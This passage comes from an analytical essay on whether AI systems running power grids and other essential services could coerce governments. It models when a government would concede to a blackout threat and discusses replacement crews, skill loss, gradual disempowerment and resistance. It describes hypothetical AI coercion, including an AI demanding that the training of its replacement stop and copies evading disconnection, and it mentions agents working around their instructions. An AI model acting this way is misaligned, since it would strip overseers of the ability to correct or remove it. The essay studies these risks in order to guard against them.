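Crescenzi's condition for giving in to a threat shows what the crew changes. The harm from the outage is the daily harm, *h*, multiplied by the takeover time, *T*. The takeover itself costs *c*, and the concession would cost *V*. If *p* is the probability that the takeover fails and the government has to concede anyway, it should give in when

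hT + c > (1 − p) × V

| Term | Crew in reserve | No crew |
|---|---|---|
| Daily harm, *h* | The same | The same |
| Takeover time, *T* | Short, and known from practice | Long, and hard to predict |
| Chance that the takeover fails, *p* | Low | Much higher |
| Cost of the concession, *V* | The same | The same |

In the earlier worked example, where the takeover was certain to succeed, the government could hold out for up to 20 days. If the takeover has an even chance of failing, the limit falls to 10 days. The lack of a crew therefore makes a takeover take longer and also reduces how long the government can hold out for one.

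A government with a replacement crew could also give in, wait for the power to return and then remove the AI system, much as it could punish a human operator later. Otherwise, it would have to keep using the system that had just coerced it, and it might face another demand the following month.

The government would then have strong reason to start training people, and the system's leverage would last only until they were ready. The government should be most reluctant to accept a demand that it stop the training, because doing so could make a temporary dependence permanent.

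A crew that could replace the AI system within hours could even prevent it from threatening a blackout. If the system's aims depended on keeping control of the grid, it would lose that control by causing a blackout and probably gain nothing.

But a crew is not enough on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki list six things that affect whether people can intervene: whether they can locate the harmful process, whether they can observe what it does, whether they can get effective authority to act, whether they can isolate the right components, how much depends on the system, and whether an independent fallback exists. If every instrument on the grid reported through the AI system, the crew might have to work from false readings. If another copy could still send commands from a data centre abroad, disconnecting the control centre would not stop the system.

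A second AI model could serve as the replacement crew if it came from another developer, had separate passwords and had practised on the same grid. It would shorten the takeover, but the government would then depend on that model and would still need a way to check its work.

### Why switching off may become more expensive

A country may lose the people who can now run its essential services without AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could lose control through a series of reasonable decisions. Companies start by letting AI write emails and handle paperwork, then put it in charge of projects, departments and supply chains, and competitors have to follow. As the work becomes faster and more complicated, people need more AI to keep up, and they lose the skills to do the work themselves. Eventually nobody can remove the AI from essential services without risking a collapse.

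In terms of the threat conditions, the harm from an outage and the takeover time both rise over the years, even if no AI system ever makes a demand. The skills may also disappear before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms have less reason to invest in training for work they expect AI to take over. If young engineers expect AI to run the grid in ten years, they may choose other careers, and the country could be short of engineers in five years.

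The MIRI essay illustrates the competitive pressure with two investment firms that use equally good AI systems to choose trades. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply follows them. If the systems are better than human traders, the second firm can make many more trades and will earn much more.

The example fits share trading better than electricity. A power company with an exclusive territory does not lose customers to a rival that checks less. Its regulator can also order it to keep a human crew and let it recover the wages through its prices. For the utility in the earlier pricing example, every $10 million a year spent on a crew would add 0.2 cents to the 12.4-cent price of a kilowatt-hour. This kind of regulation would be harder to extend to cloud companies, which compete with one another, or to armies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect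 armed forces to rely on AI because a force without it would lose to one that had it.

The essay also argues that governments probably would not use an off switch if they had one. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off all electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected that this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Herbert Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. A shutdown of widely used AI would last longer, and many people would not believe in the danger used to justify it.

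The essay acknowledges that a tribute to an inventor is a weak reason for a blackout. People do sometimes impose large outages to prevent something worse, as PG&E did with its wildfire shutoffs. But PG&E was one company acting in part of one state, against a danger Californians had already seen. The essay's argument is more persuasive for a shutdown that requires many governments to agree quickly about a danger that experts dispute.

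Sienicki and Sienicki agree that an organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it very hard to switch off a system it cannot do without, but they do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, people who retain the necessary skills and tested changeover procedures can all reduce the harm from an interruption. Their analysis identifies these arrangements as things a regulator could inspect, but it is conceptual and does not measure how many organisations keep them or how well they work.

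### Losing influence without a threat

Kulveit and colleagues think that people could lose most of their influence without any AI system seeking power. They argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people can vote or boycott companies, and partly because states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and firms need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

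In Emerson's equations, citizens' power over the state depends on how much the state needs them. If AI systems did most of the work, defended the country and generated most of the tax revenue, the state would need its citizens less, so their power over it would fall even if they needed the state as much as before.

The paper's main comparison is with rentier states, which rely largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less reason to listen to everyone else. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a government that needs little of its citizens' money can still answer to them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

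Trying to solve the problem in one area may make it worse in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can then buy food and pay rent, but they depend on the government for their income, and it no longer depends on their wages for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the overall decline in human influence, though they propose measuring it, limiting AI's influence and strengthening democratic control.

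This process would not count as political power in the sense used here, because nobody makes a threat. But it could matter more than a successful threat. A government that gives in to a threat knows what it has lost and can prepare for the next one. A gradual loss of influence might give voters no single event to react to, particularly if services kept improving.

### Would people resist?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such scenarios are too deterministic because they include many ways in which one change reinforces another but none in which society pushes back. People appear mostly as onlookers, although new technology has often led to organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits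 on the use of AI.

He also expects AI to spread through countries at different speeds and with different results, because the European Union, China and the United States, for example, have different laws, labour markets and relations between government and business. A country that kept human crews could show others that doing so was possible, and might be able to lend them engineers.

Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or global, but a weaker reason to think that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers have the most leverage before AI can replace them, when the danger may still seem remote.

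Some people would also defend the technology. Jedlička imagines a bloc of companies and workers who depend on AI for their livelihoods and want it to expand. The protests that made Nepal's government restore social media in 2025 were partly about corruption, but they suggest that crowds can form to protect a service they rely on.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, rejects the idea that AI is like a separate species. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they do not think this requires drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs. They also apply the word "normal" to electricity and the internet, so it does not mean unimportant.

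If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the owners of an AI-run grid would still operate it in practice, and most of the sceptic's premises would hold as they do for a power company. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike anything before it. The disobedient agents of 2026 give that objection some support, because they worked around their instructions, which an electrical transformer does not do. But the agents do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose argument is partly about how people ought to treat AI. Better permissions and monitoring might also keep such agents under control.

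The comparison between AI and electricity is less reassuring than it seems. Society cannot do without electricity for long, but it still controls the supply because engineers understand the grid, regulators can give orders to the companies, and someone else can usually run the equipment if a company refuses. An AI system could be a normal technology in every other respect and still be very hard to remove from a grid that no living engineer had ever run.
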